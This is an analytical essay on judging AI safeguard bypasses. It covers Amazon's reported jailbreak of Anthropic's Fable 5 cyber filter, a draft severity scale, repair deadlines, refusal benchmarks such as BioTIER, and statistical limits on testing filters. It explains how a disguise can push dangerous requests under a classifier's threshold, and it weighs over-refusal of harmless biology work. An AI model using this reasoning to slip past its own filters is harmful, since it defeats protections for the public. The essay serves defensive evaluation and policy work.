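Even if Anthropic's comparison is accurate, a task that every model can do, from the weakest to the strongest, can't show how much of Fable's ability the technique unlocked. Amazon's researchers tested known and planted flaws, and Fable might or might not have found much harder ones if asked. The blogger Zvi makes this objection in *The Once And Future Fable #3* by describing a bear that does no harm, eating just two flowers, but has still got out of its cage.

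He rejects the objection in this case because he thinks the model was working as intended, and he proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong. Testers would take real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, some testers would attack the software using Fable and the reported technique, and others would use the two weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. If it did better, the government had reason to worry, however trivial Amazon's own examples were.

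Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its account of the testing doesn't include an experiment like this. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter, supports the company's conclusion. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he says that nobody can hand Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon doesn't claim otherwise. Stamos is an expert and his judgement is plausible, but he probably hadn't seen the written description of the technique, and a few days of testing could have provided a measurement instead.

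The two sides were also judging different claims. Anthropic's position was that the safeguards keep Fable 5's risk comparable to that of models already on the market. Amazon's examples don't refute that, provided the comparison with other models holds. One patched file would have refuted a claim that Fable would never help the public find a security flaw, but Anthropic didn't claim that. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that an administration official said the government doesn't see other models as national security threats. If GPT-5.5 has the demonstrated ability too, it would be hard to hold that view and also regard the ability as dangerous. The view makes more sense if officials feared what else the technique might unlock.

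The bypass may also have been only part of the reason. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* cites two unnamed White House officials who say the administration had considered sanctions for weeks. It had approved access to Mythos for 111 organisations, and then learned that about 50 more already had it, including a South Korean telecommunications company that it suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic disputes part of this account and says the administration first threatened export controls on 12 June. If the officials are right, no evidence about Fable's filter could have fully answered the government's concern. Their account would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose safeguards nobody had accused of failing.

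Both sides accept that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release. Anthropic wants a process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. Zvi thinks officials deserve some deference when they assert an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down. Anthropic argues that if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, developers could hardly release anything. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has examined, which supports that argument. But if narrow bypasses never mattered, a developer could dismiss any bypass by calling it narrow, so developers need a way to tell narrow bypasses from broader ones.

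### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

Anthropic sorts bypasses by what they let through. A minor bypass allows requests that the filter blocks only as a precaution. A narrow harmful bypass allows a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass allows a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies every Fable 5 bypass reported by 30 June as minor.

The minor group exists because of what Anthropic calls the safety margin. A filter can't identify dangerous requests with certainty, so the company makes it block many that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Users noticed, and the open letter describes the launch-day restrictions as a source of humour among security professionals.

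An example with invented numbers shows how the margin works. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and the dangerous requests are those that score 70 or more. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers any request's score by 25 points. If the filter blocks everything from 50 up, a dangerous request that scored 70 now scores 45 and gets through. If the filter blocks everything from 20 up, that request stays blocked, and the disguise frees only requests that originally scored between 20 and 44, none of which are dangerous.

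A tester who sees one harmless request get through doesn't know how strong the disguise is. If it lowers scores by 60 points, it also lets through dangerous requests that scored up to 79 without it. The developer therefore has to try the same disguise on the most dangerous requests before calling the bypass minor. Testing only a harmless request has the same weakness as the evidence about Fable, where the published examples were all easy.

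Cybersecurity makes the sorting harder, because the same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on the answer. In a more detailed post, Anthropic lists four categories of use:

- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, or finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models can already find;
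- benign use, such as debugging, or fixing simple or already identified flaws.

The filters should block everything in the top two categories and allow the benign uses, while many of the low-risk requests fall into the safety margin. But if a user asks the model to fix a file, the filter may be unable to distinguish a beginner's mistake from a flaw that only Mythos could find. Amazon's request looked benign by this list, and according to Anthropic, the results were low-risk at most.

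The list also helps outsiders check the company's judgement, but Anthropic published it after the dispute. The specification should state which requests fall in the margin, as well as the pass mark. Otherwise, the developer can move an embarrassing request into the margin after someone finds a bypass and call the bypass minor.

Even the meaning of "jailbreak" can shift this way. In another dispute about Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. This definition excludes minor jailbreaks, while the broader usage includes them. Both are defensible, but a company that counts jailbreaks has to say which it is using.

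### The draft severity scale

Software companies share a system for rating flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but AI companies have no shared system for rating bypasses. Anthropic argues that, as a result, developers can't agree on which findings are urgent and governments can't agree on when to act. In July 2026 it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Raters score each bypass on four axes.

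| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | Widely available tools do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models he needs to turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
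| Discoverability | How easily he can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum gives a level of 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A bypass with zero capability gain gets level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

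Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak with the same result today is level 0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

By this reasoning, Anthropic would presumably give Amazon's technique a zero, while someone who believed the government's claim about Mythos-level capabilities would start near the top of the same axis. Using the scale wouldn't have ended the June dispute, but both sides would have seen that they disagreed about one measurable quantity. The scale also makes a mistaken zero more harmful. If the rater looks only at what the reporter demonstrated, a dangerous technique will get a low score when the reporter happened to choose easy examples. A zero should therefore require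 a test on tasks that weaker models can't do, along the lines Zvi suggests.

Adding up the axes can hide important differences. If each runs from 0 to 4, a technique that gives experts a severe new ability, but works on only one flaw, takes great skill and remains secret, scores 4 in total. A technique that scores 1 on every axis gets the same total. Anthropic's draft partly deals with this by letting the rater raise the final level, for example when a single output is dangerous enough by itself (such as a new critical flaw in widely used software), when nobody can repair the bypass soon, or when the bypass combines with other unrepaired findings.

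The rater may never set the level below the calculated one. This stops a company from overriding an awkward result with a lower level, though the company could still score the axes leniently. A stronger rule would have the person who reported the bypass score it separately, and would require both scores to be published when they differ.

A score also needs a date, because the level could go up or down without any change to the safeguard. A technique gets zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it private, but full marks once newspapers print it, as they did with Amazon's within days. Its capability gain may fall in the meantime as other companies release better models.

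Some criticism concerns who is writing the scale. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* says Anthropic is bidding to write rules for the whole industry, though it agrees, based on what it calls very limited knowledge, that the bypass was minor at most. In *Fable is Back*, Alberto objects that users have no say in how much caution is appropriate, even though their requests are the ones refused.

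### Deciding in advance when to suspend

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its June announcement doesn't give a deadline for finishing a repair or a severity threshold for voluntarily suspending a model. Without a deadline and a threshold, a developer has to negotiate both while the bypass is still unrepaired, as Anthropic did.

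The developer with the biology filter could add a table like this to its one-page specification. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Finding | Effect on the claim | Immediate step | Repair deadline | If the repair is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity not yet known | On hold | Try the technique on all 20 secret questions within 48 hours | – | Treat it as universal |
| Only harmless requests get through, even after that test | Stands | Record it and publish the count | 30 days | Review at the next retest |
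| An answer that removes a major obstacle | Fails | Block the whole topic, including harmless questions | 7 days | Topic stays blocked |
| Universal, known only to the reporter | Fails | Limit biology questions to verified users | 72 hours | Suspend the public application |
| Universal and public | Fails | Suspend biology answers for everyone | Before access returns | Suspension continues |

The right deadlines depend on how fast an attacker can do harm. A month was short enough in Clymer and colleagues' example because a biological attack takes months to prepare, but an attacker who gets a working software exploit may use it the same day. A cyber version of the table would need much shorter deadlines, and one severe answer might justify suspension.

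The responses in most rows don't include switching the model off, because suspension also does harm. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June, security teams lost access along with everyone else, and the open letter argued that this helped attackers, who could use other models. Partial measures do less harm. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the user still gets a reply. In Amazon's case, this reply may well contain the same patches, since Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. Using the weaker model therefore makes sense as a way to withhold what only Fable can do, but it wouldn't keep the flaws secret.

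The rules also have to specify who must be told about a bypass, and when. Kahn writes that it remains unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguras so that officials can test them. It has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for security researchers, for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The announcement doesn't mention payment, although the company pays for universal jailbreaks through its existing bounty. Researchers who have to spend weeks on a bypass may prefer to be paid, so an unpaid programme will probably attract more minor findings than serious ones.

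After confirming a bypass, the developer should search its records for anyone who had already used it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. If a technique has been circulating for 50 days, records from the first 20 days will be missing, so a search that finds nothing won't rule out misuse during that time.

### Checking more than the reported technique

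Before the controls were lifted, Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in Amazon's report, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Zvi wrote that a narrow fix was probably easy and a global one probably impossible. Anthropic's figure of over 99% suggests that he was right about the narrow fix. Moussouris seems to have been right that a fix would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

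Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view. Lutnick has said publicly only that his department worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which isn't a finding about how hard the safeguards are to break.

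The 99% applies to one technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it is based on. Even if the figure is right, an attacker who keeps retrying may well get through eventually. Anthropic says that in the rare cases where something gets through, it may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, so the real risk could be lower.

More important is whether the repair works against an attacker who changes the technique slightly. The developer can ask people who haven't seen the repair to write related techniques, and run them before and after it. These invented results for the biology filter compare two possible repairs:

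| Test | Before | Narrow repair | Broad repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported technique gets through | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten related techniques get through, on average | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Older known jailbreaks get through | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless biology questions blocked | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

If the developer tested only the reported technique, both repairs would look perfect. The narrow one leaves most of the weakness in place, and the reporter could probably break the filter again the next day. The broad one fixes most of the weakness but blocks more than the 1% of harmless questions that the specification allows. The developer then has to improve the repair, or raise the limit openly and accept that the filter will refuse more biologists. Testing older jailbreaks matters too, because training a filter against a new attack can weaken it against old ones.

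There is little published evidence on how quickly developers repair bypasses. Anthropic built and deployed its new classifier within the 19 days between the order and Fable's return, but that period also included negotiations in Washington, so the work itself may have taken much less time. In February, the company had admitted that it was fixing private biology jailbreaks more slowly than it had hoped. Developers could make repair times comparable by publishing the dates on which someone reported each serious bypass, a temporary measure stopped it, and a repair passed the wider test.

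A repaired filter is a new version, so under the specification the 20 clean campaigns no longer support the claim. Repeating all of them would take 800 hours, and a developer that had to do this after every small repair might be tempted to leave minor bypasses unfixed. The developer could instead release the repair once it passes the wider test, describe the claim as provisional, and run the full set of campaigns within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days. The new campaigns should include the person who found the bypass, if that person is willing.

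A developer should also retest a filter after making it less strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update after which the biology classifier blocks many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. This helps biologists, but a smaller safety margin means that a weaker disguise may be enough to get a dangerous answer, so the developer should reassess bypasses it once classed as minor.

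## How high should the bar be?

The pass marks and repair deadlines in the biology developer's specification are illustrative, and no official body has published real ones. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess.

People could look at the same test results and disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose experts need 60 hours on average to break the developer's filter, but only two hours to break the filter on an equally capable model that a rival already sells. A regulator might compare the 60 hours with a minimum that every company has to meet. A biosecurity expert might first ask how much the model would help an attacker, because a more dangerous model needs a better filter. The developer's sales team might say that ten hours would be enough,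 because attackers will use the rival's product anyway. An economist might weigh the harm that a stricter filter would prevent against the research it would block.

### The same minimum for every developer

The best argument for a common minimum is that an attacker can choose the weakest model on the market. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured how much he gains from this choice. Their benchmark, made at SecureBio, has 542 questions written by 15 specialists with doctorates:

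- 249 concern catastrophic harm, such as how to obtain a dangerous pathogen. A model should refuse them for practically everyone.
- 149 concern research with both good and harmful uses. A model should refuse them for the general public and answer them for verified scientists.
- 144 are harmless, although many deliberately touch on risky subjects. A model should always answer these.

The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times. If a company's filter didn't block the request, three other AI models voted on whether the answer contained the requested content.

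DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the 398 high-risk questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. An attacker using only DeepSeek-V3.1 would have got answers to 379 of the questions. Using five more models would have added just nine answers, so access to the model that refused least mattered far more than the number of models.

Marshall and colleagues didn't grade the 379 answers, and the laxest models were mostly old, small or open-weight, so many of the answers may have been poor. But leading models were lax too. In July 2026, one from each of four companies was tested again, and between them they answered about 60% of the high-risk questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also estimates that closed models lead open ones by only about four months.

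A single minimum is hard to set because some models are much more dangerous than others. Requiring every filter to withstand 40 hours of expert attack would make a company with a weak and harmless model pay for tests it doesn't need, but if the minimum were five hours, the company with the most dangerous model could meet it and do no more. Timm and colleagues propose a low minimum, and several leading models still fail it.

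Companies that build to the same test may also share the same gaps. Most of the 52 models answered every question in one group of high-risk questions, whose subject the researchers keep secret. Even for the four strictest models, that group made up 42% to 45% of the high-risk questions they answered but should have refused. A model could therefore pass with a high average score and have almost no protection on one dangerous subject, so each subject should have its own minimum score.

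A high rank doesn't show that a model meets a minimum standard either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks its model second of 13 at refusing high-risk questions, with a score of 64.6%. More than a dozen models did better than Beam in SecureBio's own, larger comparison. Beam also refused the catastrophic questions slightly less often than the dual-use ones (62.9% against 67.3%), which the overall score doesn't show.

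AI companies may set the minimum themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes plans for a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They know more than anyone else about what filters can achieve, but they also have a reason to choose a minimum that their current products already meet.

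### A bar that rises with the danger

OpenAI and Anthropic already require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, but the thresholds that trigger them are far apart. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and one for help with new ones. It provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past the lower threshold in May 2025. A year later, it judged that Opus 4.8 had not reached the upper one. A rule with only these two thresholds would allow the same filter for both models, even if the newer one could help an attacker much more.

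The wording of the steps is also open to interpretation. Anthropic has acknowledged that the upper threshold's phrase "significant help", taken "at face value", would already describe Opus 4.7 and many other models.

GovAI's 2026 report on biological safeguards, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti, tries to fill in the space between the steps. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, for each category of biological risk, along with false positives on harmless prompts.
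2. Report in a standard form how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Judge whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, not once per model.
4. Specify how the requirements tighten as uplift grows within a capability tier.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
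7. Add oversight wherever vetted users get a less restricted model.

The third recommendation is needed because a result from one deployment is poor evidence about another. NTI (2026), a security organisation that runs a working group on biological evaluations, points out that changing a system's prompts, tools or safeguards can change its score.

Marshall and colleagues' retest supports the fifth recommendation. Within weeks, and with the same questions and grading, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the high-risk questions rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. A customer who relied on the May result for GPT-5.5 would have overestimated its protection in July.

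To follow the fourth recommendation, the developer with the biology filter could hold the residual risk constant. If a new model would do twice as much harm each time the filter failed, the filter would have to fail half as often. After 20 clean campaigns, the 95% upper bound on the filter's failure rate is 14% per campaign. Halving that bound takes 42 clean campaigns in total, so the testing required roughly doubles each time the harm per failure doubles.

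A rising bar is hard to apply because uplift is hard to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how much frontier models improved non-experts' odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery plan had a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. A developer could justify very different amounts of testing from the two ends of that interval. Unlike a fixed minimum, a rising bar also lets a developer save money by measuring uplift badly and getting a low number. Outsiders should therefore check the capability tests as carefully as the attacks on the filter, and the developer should use the upper end of the interval.

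GovAI also sketches how a developer could combine results for the whole set of safeguards into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequate against different threat actors. This invented scale for the biology developer illustrates the idea:

| Level | Threat actor the deployment should stop | Filter | Bans | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A novice who copies a published jailbreak | No known public jailbreak works | Within a week | Anyone |
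| 2 | A novice with a month to spend | Experts need at least 160 hours | Within three days | Verified payment details |
| 3 | A small group that includes an experienced jailbreaker | No break in 59 expert campaigns of 160 hours | Within one day | Verified identity |

The columns are hard to combine into one level when, for example, a deployment has a level 3 filter and level 1 bans. Using the lowest score may be too strict, because an attacker benefits from slow bans only after getting past the filter. An average may be too generous, because the same disguise may fool both the filter and the monitor that triggers the bans. The developer can use the scale to choose which threat actor to test against, but should award a level only after people with that actor's skill and resources have attacked the whole deployment.

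### What attackers can already get elsewhere

If an attacker can get equally good help from another company, a filter does little good but still hinders scientists. On this view, the developer should count only marginal risk, the risk its own release adds to what already exists. Anthropic made an argument of this kind in response to Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, when it showed that other models could find the same flaws.

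OpenAI has written the idea into its Preparedness Framework. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and three conditions apply:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
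- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to support that claim.

One objection to a clause like OpenAI's is that every developer can cite the others. Suppose five companies have filters that withstand 40 hours of expert attack, and a sixth releases an equally dangerous model whose filter withstands only five hours. The clause would let each of the five weaken its filter to six hours. If a seventh company then released a model whose filter withstands one hour, they could weaken theirs to two. They would have announced every step and always kept stronger filters than the company they cited, but their filters would withstand 95% less attack time than at the start.

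OpenAI answers with its conditions, which it says are there to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The third prevents OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards but lets it come very close. The first does more if OpenAI applies it strictly, because OpenAI would then have to count the risk of adding another weak filter. A company with a weak filter can repair it, or a government can order the company to withdraw the model, but if six companies have weak filters, attackers can still use the other five models. Weakening another filter therefore adds risk even if attackers already have a model they can use.

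The developer also needs better evidence for the first condition than a list of a rival's answers. BioTIER doesn't measure accuracy, so a rival model's low refusal rate can't show that attackers would get equally good help from it. To show that, the developer would have to give both models the same difficult tasks, bypass the safeguards on each, and have biologists grade the answers.

The framework also gives OpenAI a less demanding way to take its rivals into account. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence about their safeguards. The three conditions don't explicitly cover this step. If the group considered the existing risk high, it could accept a weaker filter without formally lowering the requirement or announcing the change.

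When OpenAI measures capability, it compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by other companies can't make the same model seem less dangerous. A similar fixed date for safeguards would stop companies from lowering them step by step by pointing to one another, but it would also make a company go on blocking information long after everyone could get it elsewhere. As a compromise, a developer could cite a rival only after an outside body has confirmed the comparison. It could never cite a company that had itself lowered its safeguards for this reason, and the exception would end when the rival repaired its filter.

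No such body was ready when the government acted against Fable 5. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes officials improvising through informal talks and reportedly giving Anthropic 90 minutes to shut out foreign nationals. That is too little time to compare several models' answers properly.

### The cost of blocking harmless work

Strict filters also do harm. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out that the information needed for a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. If developers considered only misuse when setting the bar, they would always favour blocking more.

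Alternatively, the developer could compare expected harm with lost benefit. It would tighten its filter until the value of the work blocked by the next step exceeded the reduction in expected harm. Kaur derives a threshold for the strength of evidence from a similar comparison.

In the worked example of expected harm, the safeguarded model added 85 deaths a year. Suppose a stricter filter would reduce this to 45 but block another million harmless questions a year, or 25,000 for each death avoided. That seems an easy choice if the estimate of 85 is right, since most of those users could rephrase the question or look up the answer. But the estimate came from very uncertain inputs, and the plausible range was 5 to 990. If the stricter filter removed the same share of the added deaths across that range, it would block anywhere from about 2,000 to 425,000 harmless questions for each death avoided.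 The benefits of answering those questions are no easier to estimate, because nobody knows how many would have led to a treatment. The company also earns money from the benefits, while the public bears most of the risk, so the company shouldn't be the only one to make this calculation.

A developer can measure how often it blocks harmless work without putting a value on it. BioTIER does this with its 144 harmless questions. These are the results for some of the models, where the first run took place between April and July 2026:

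| Model | High-risk questions refused, first run | High-risk questions refused, 2 July | Harmless questions answered, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | – | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 47.1% | – | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | – | 98–100% |

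A model that refused everything would get a perfect score in the first two columns, so the one-page specification sets a false-positive limit as well as a pass mark. If the pass mark were refusing 95% of high-risk questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pass. If a model also had to answer 95% of the harmless questions, none of the 52 models would have passed in the first run. If a model had to refuse 75% of high-risk questions and answer 95% of harmless ones, Grok 4.20 would have passed in its first run and failed in July.

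The strictest models made most of their mistakes on harmless questions close to a dangerous subject, and far fewer on ordinary biology. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to the boundary, so Sonnet 4.6's 76.3% doesn't mean that it refuses a quarter of biologists' work. The choice of harmless questions can matter as much as the limit on how many may be blocked. The specification allows the filter to block 1% of questions from working biologists, but a filter could meet that limit while blocking most questions from the few who study dangerous viruses. The developer should set a separate limit for this group.

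A developer can sometimes improve protection without making a model less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far more high-risk questions in July than before, and its score on the harmless ones barely changed. Google had apparently added a filter outside the model. External filtering had previously blocked none of the high-risk questions, but in July it accounted for nearly all the refusals. The model started from a low refusal rate, where improvements may be easier, so the results don't show that a company could go from 95% to 99% with as little effect on usefulness.

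A good BioTIER score wouldn't be enough evidence on its own. Each question is asked directly, in English and once per conversation, with no attempt to jailbreak the model. Developers can also train a model on a benchmark's questions, so Marshall and colleagues withhold some to detect this.

Much of the conflict between safety and usefulness comes from applying one rule to everyone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that developers needn't choose between blanket restrictions and permissive rules if they can take the user into account. For specialised biological tools, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers based on the tool's risk and whether the user has a legitimate purpose. BioTIER's 149 dual-use questions would fit such a system, because a model should refuse them in the public application but answer them in one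 for verified virologists. The developer then needs separate pass marks for each application, and those for the virologists' version depend on its identity checks.

The developer can draw on more than one of the four positions. It could meet a common minimum on every subject, add testing in proportion to the model's uplift, and, when two filters are both safe enough, choose the one that hinders biologists less. Rivals' products are the least reliable basis for setting the bar, because comparison with them can only lower it and the developer has a stake in the result.

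### How security certification rates attackers

Other industries have had to decide how much evidence is enough, and the closest comparison is the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. In its vulnerability analysis, evaluators look for ways to attack the product and rate each attack by the effort it takes. Version 3.1 of its evaluation manual (2017) gives points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. Points for time, for example, range from 0 for an attack that takes up to a day to 19 for one that takes more than six months. The easiest successful attack determines which attackers the product resists.

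Here is how some attacks on the biology filter might score, assuming unlimited access to the chat application and ordinary equipment, neither of which earns any points:

| Easiest attack found | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Total | Attackers the filter resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert needs seven hours | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | None |
| An expert needs one week | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | None |
| An expert needs one week and design details known only to the filter team | 1 | 6 | 7 | 14 | Enhanced-basic |
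| An expert needs five months | 15 | 6 | 0 | 21 | Moderate |

A product needs at least 10 points to resist even a "basic" attacker. The UK AI Security Institute broke two biology systems, one in ten minutes and the other in seven hours, and both would get 6 points and fail. AI developers would need a scale with finer divisions at the bottom, but they could adopt the method. It requires evaluators to rate the difficulty of an attack in several respects, so a developer can't hide that an attack was otherwise easy by pointing out that only an expert found it.

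A rating no longer holds once an attacker publishes the method, and the five-month jailbreak's score would fall from 21 to 0. Ordinary software has the same problem with published flaws. European guidance for smartcards gives separate points for finding an attack and for repeating it, partly because someone repeating it may still need physical equipment. Someone repeating a jailbreak needs almost nothing, so a developer using this scale should give both scores and lower the rating on the day a method leaks.

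### What drug trials can and can't teach

Since 1962, American law has required a company to show by "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug works before selling it. For a trial to count as adequate, Food and Drug Administration regulations require the company to write down the aims and the method of analysis, compare the drug with a control, and reduce bias in how it assigns patients and judges the results. The company often needs two successful trials, though the agency can accept one with other confirming evidence.

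Several of these rules fit safeguards well. A drug company has to prove its claim to a regulator that can refuse approval, which no AI developer in the United States has to do. If a trial finds no difference between a new drug and an established one, both may have worked or neither may have, so the regulations require the company to assess whether the trial could have detected a difference. Positive controls address the same problem in red-teaming.

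Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised, preregistered trial that measured uplift by testing whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work relevant to virology. It found no statistically significant overall effect, though there were signs that the models helped with individual steps. Few people in either group completed the work, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. Even a well-designed trial can leave a developer without an answer when success is rare.

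Unlike a disease, an attacker can also study a filter and choose the request it handles worst. Drug trials mainly measure an average effect. A drug that helps 70% of patients may be a great success, but a filter that stops 70% of attackers may be a failure if one of the others publishes his method. Two successful trials would therefore be weaker evidence for a filter than for a drug, even if both were perfectly run.

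### Why testing can't support every bar

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing couldn't show that software was reliable enough for the most critical aircraft systems. The target for those systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight.

Suppose software fails at a constant rate λ, and engineers start with no idea what that rate is. After t hours without a failure, their belief about the rate has the density t × e^(−λt). The chance that the software will survive another s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over that belief, which is t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so engineers who wanted even odds of a billion hours without a failure would first have to test the software for a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

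By the same formula, after its 800 hours of unsuccessful attacks, the biology filter would have an even chance of surviving another 800 hours of attacks by similar testers, and about a 9% chance of surviving 8,000. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar products or the use of several independently written programs, and concluded that it could help but not nearly enough to make up the difference. An engineer can be confident in a figure like one in a billion after the test only by being almost certain of it beforehand.

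The formula is less reliable for a filter. It assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the filter will face the same kinds of input in use as in testing, but an attacker looks for inputs that testers missed.

This puts a practical limit on the bar. If the developer required its filter to fail in fewer than one campaign in a million, it would need about three million clean campaigns, so it could never show that it had met the standard. Littlewood and Strigini advised against designs that need software to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. The biology developer could require a failure rate below 5%, which takes 59 clean campaigns to show, and release the model only if other barriers, such as companies that check orders for synthetic DNA, made that rate tolerable. If no such barriers existed and a single failure could cause a catastrophe, the public release would have to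 wait, however well the filter had done in its tests.
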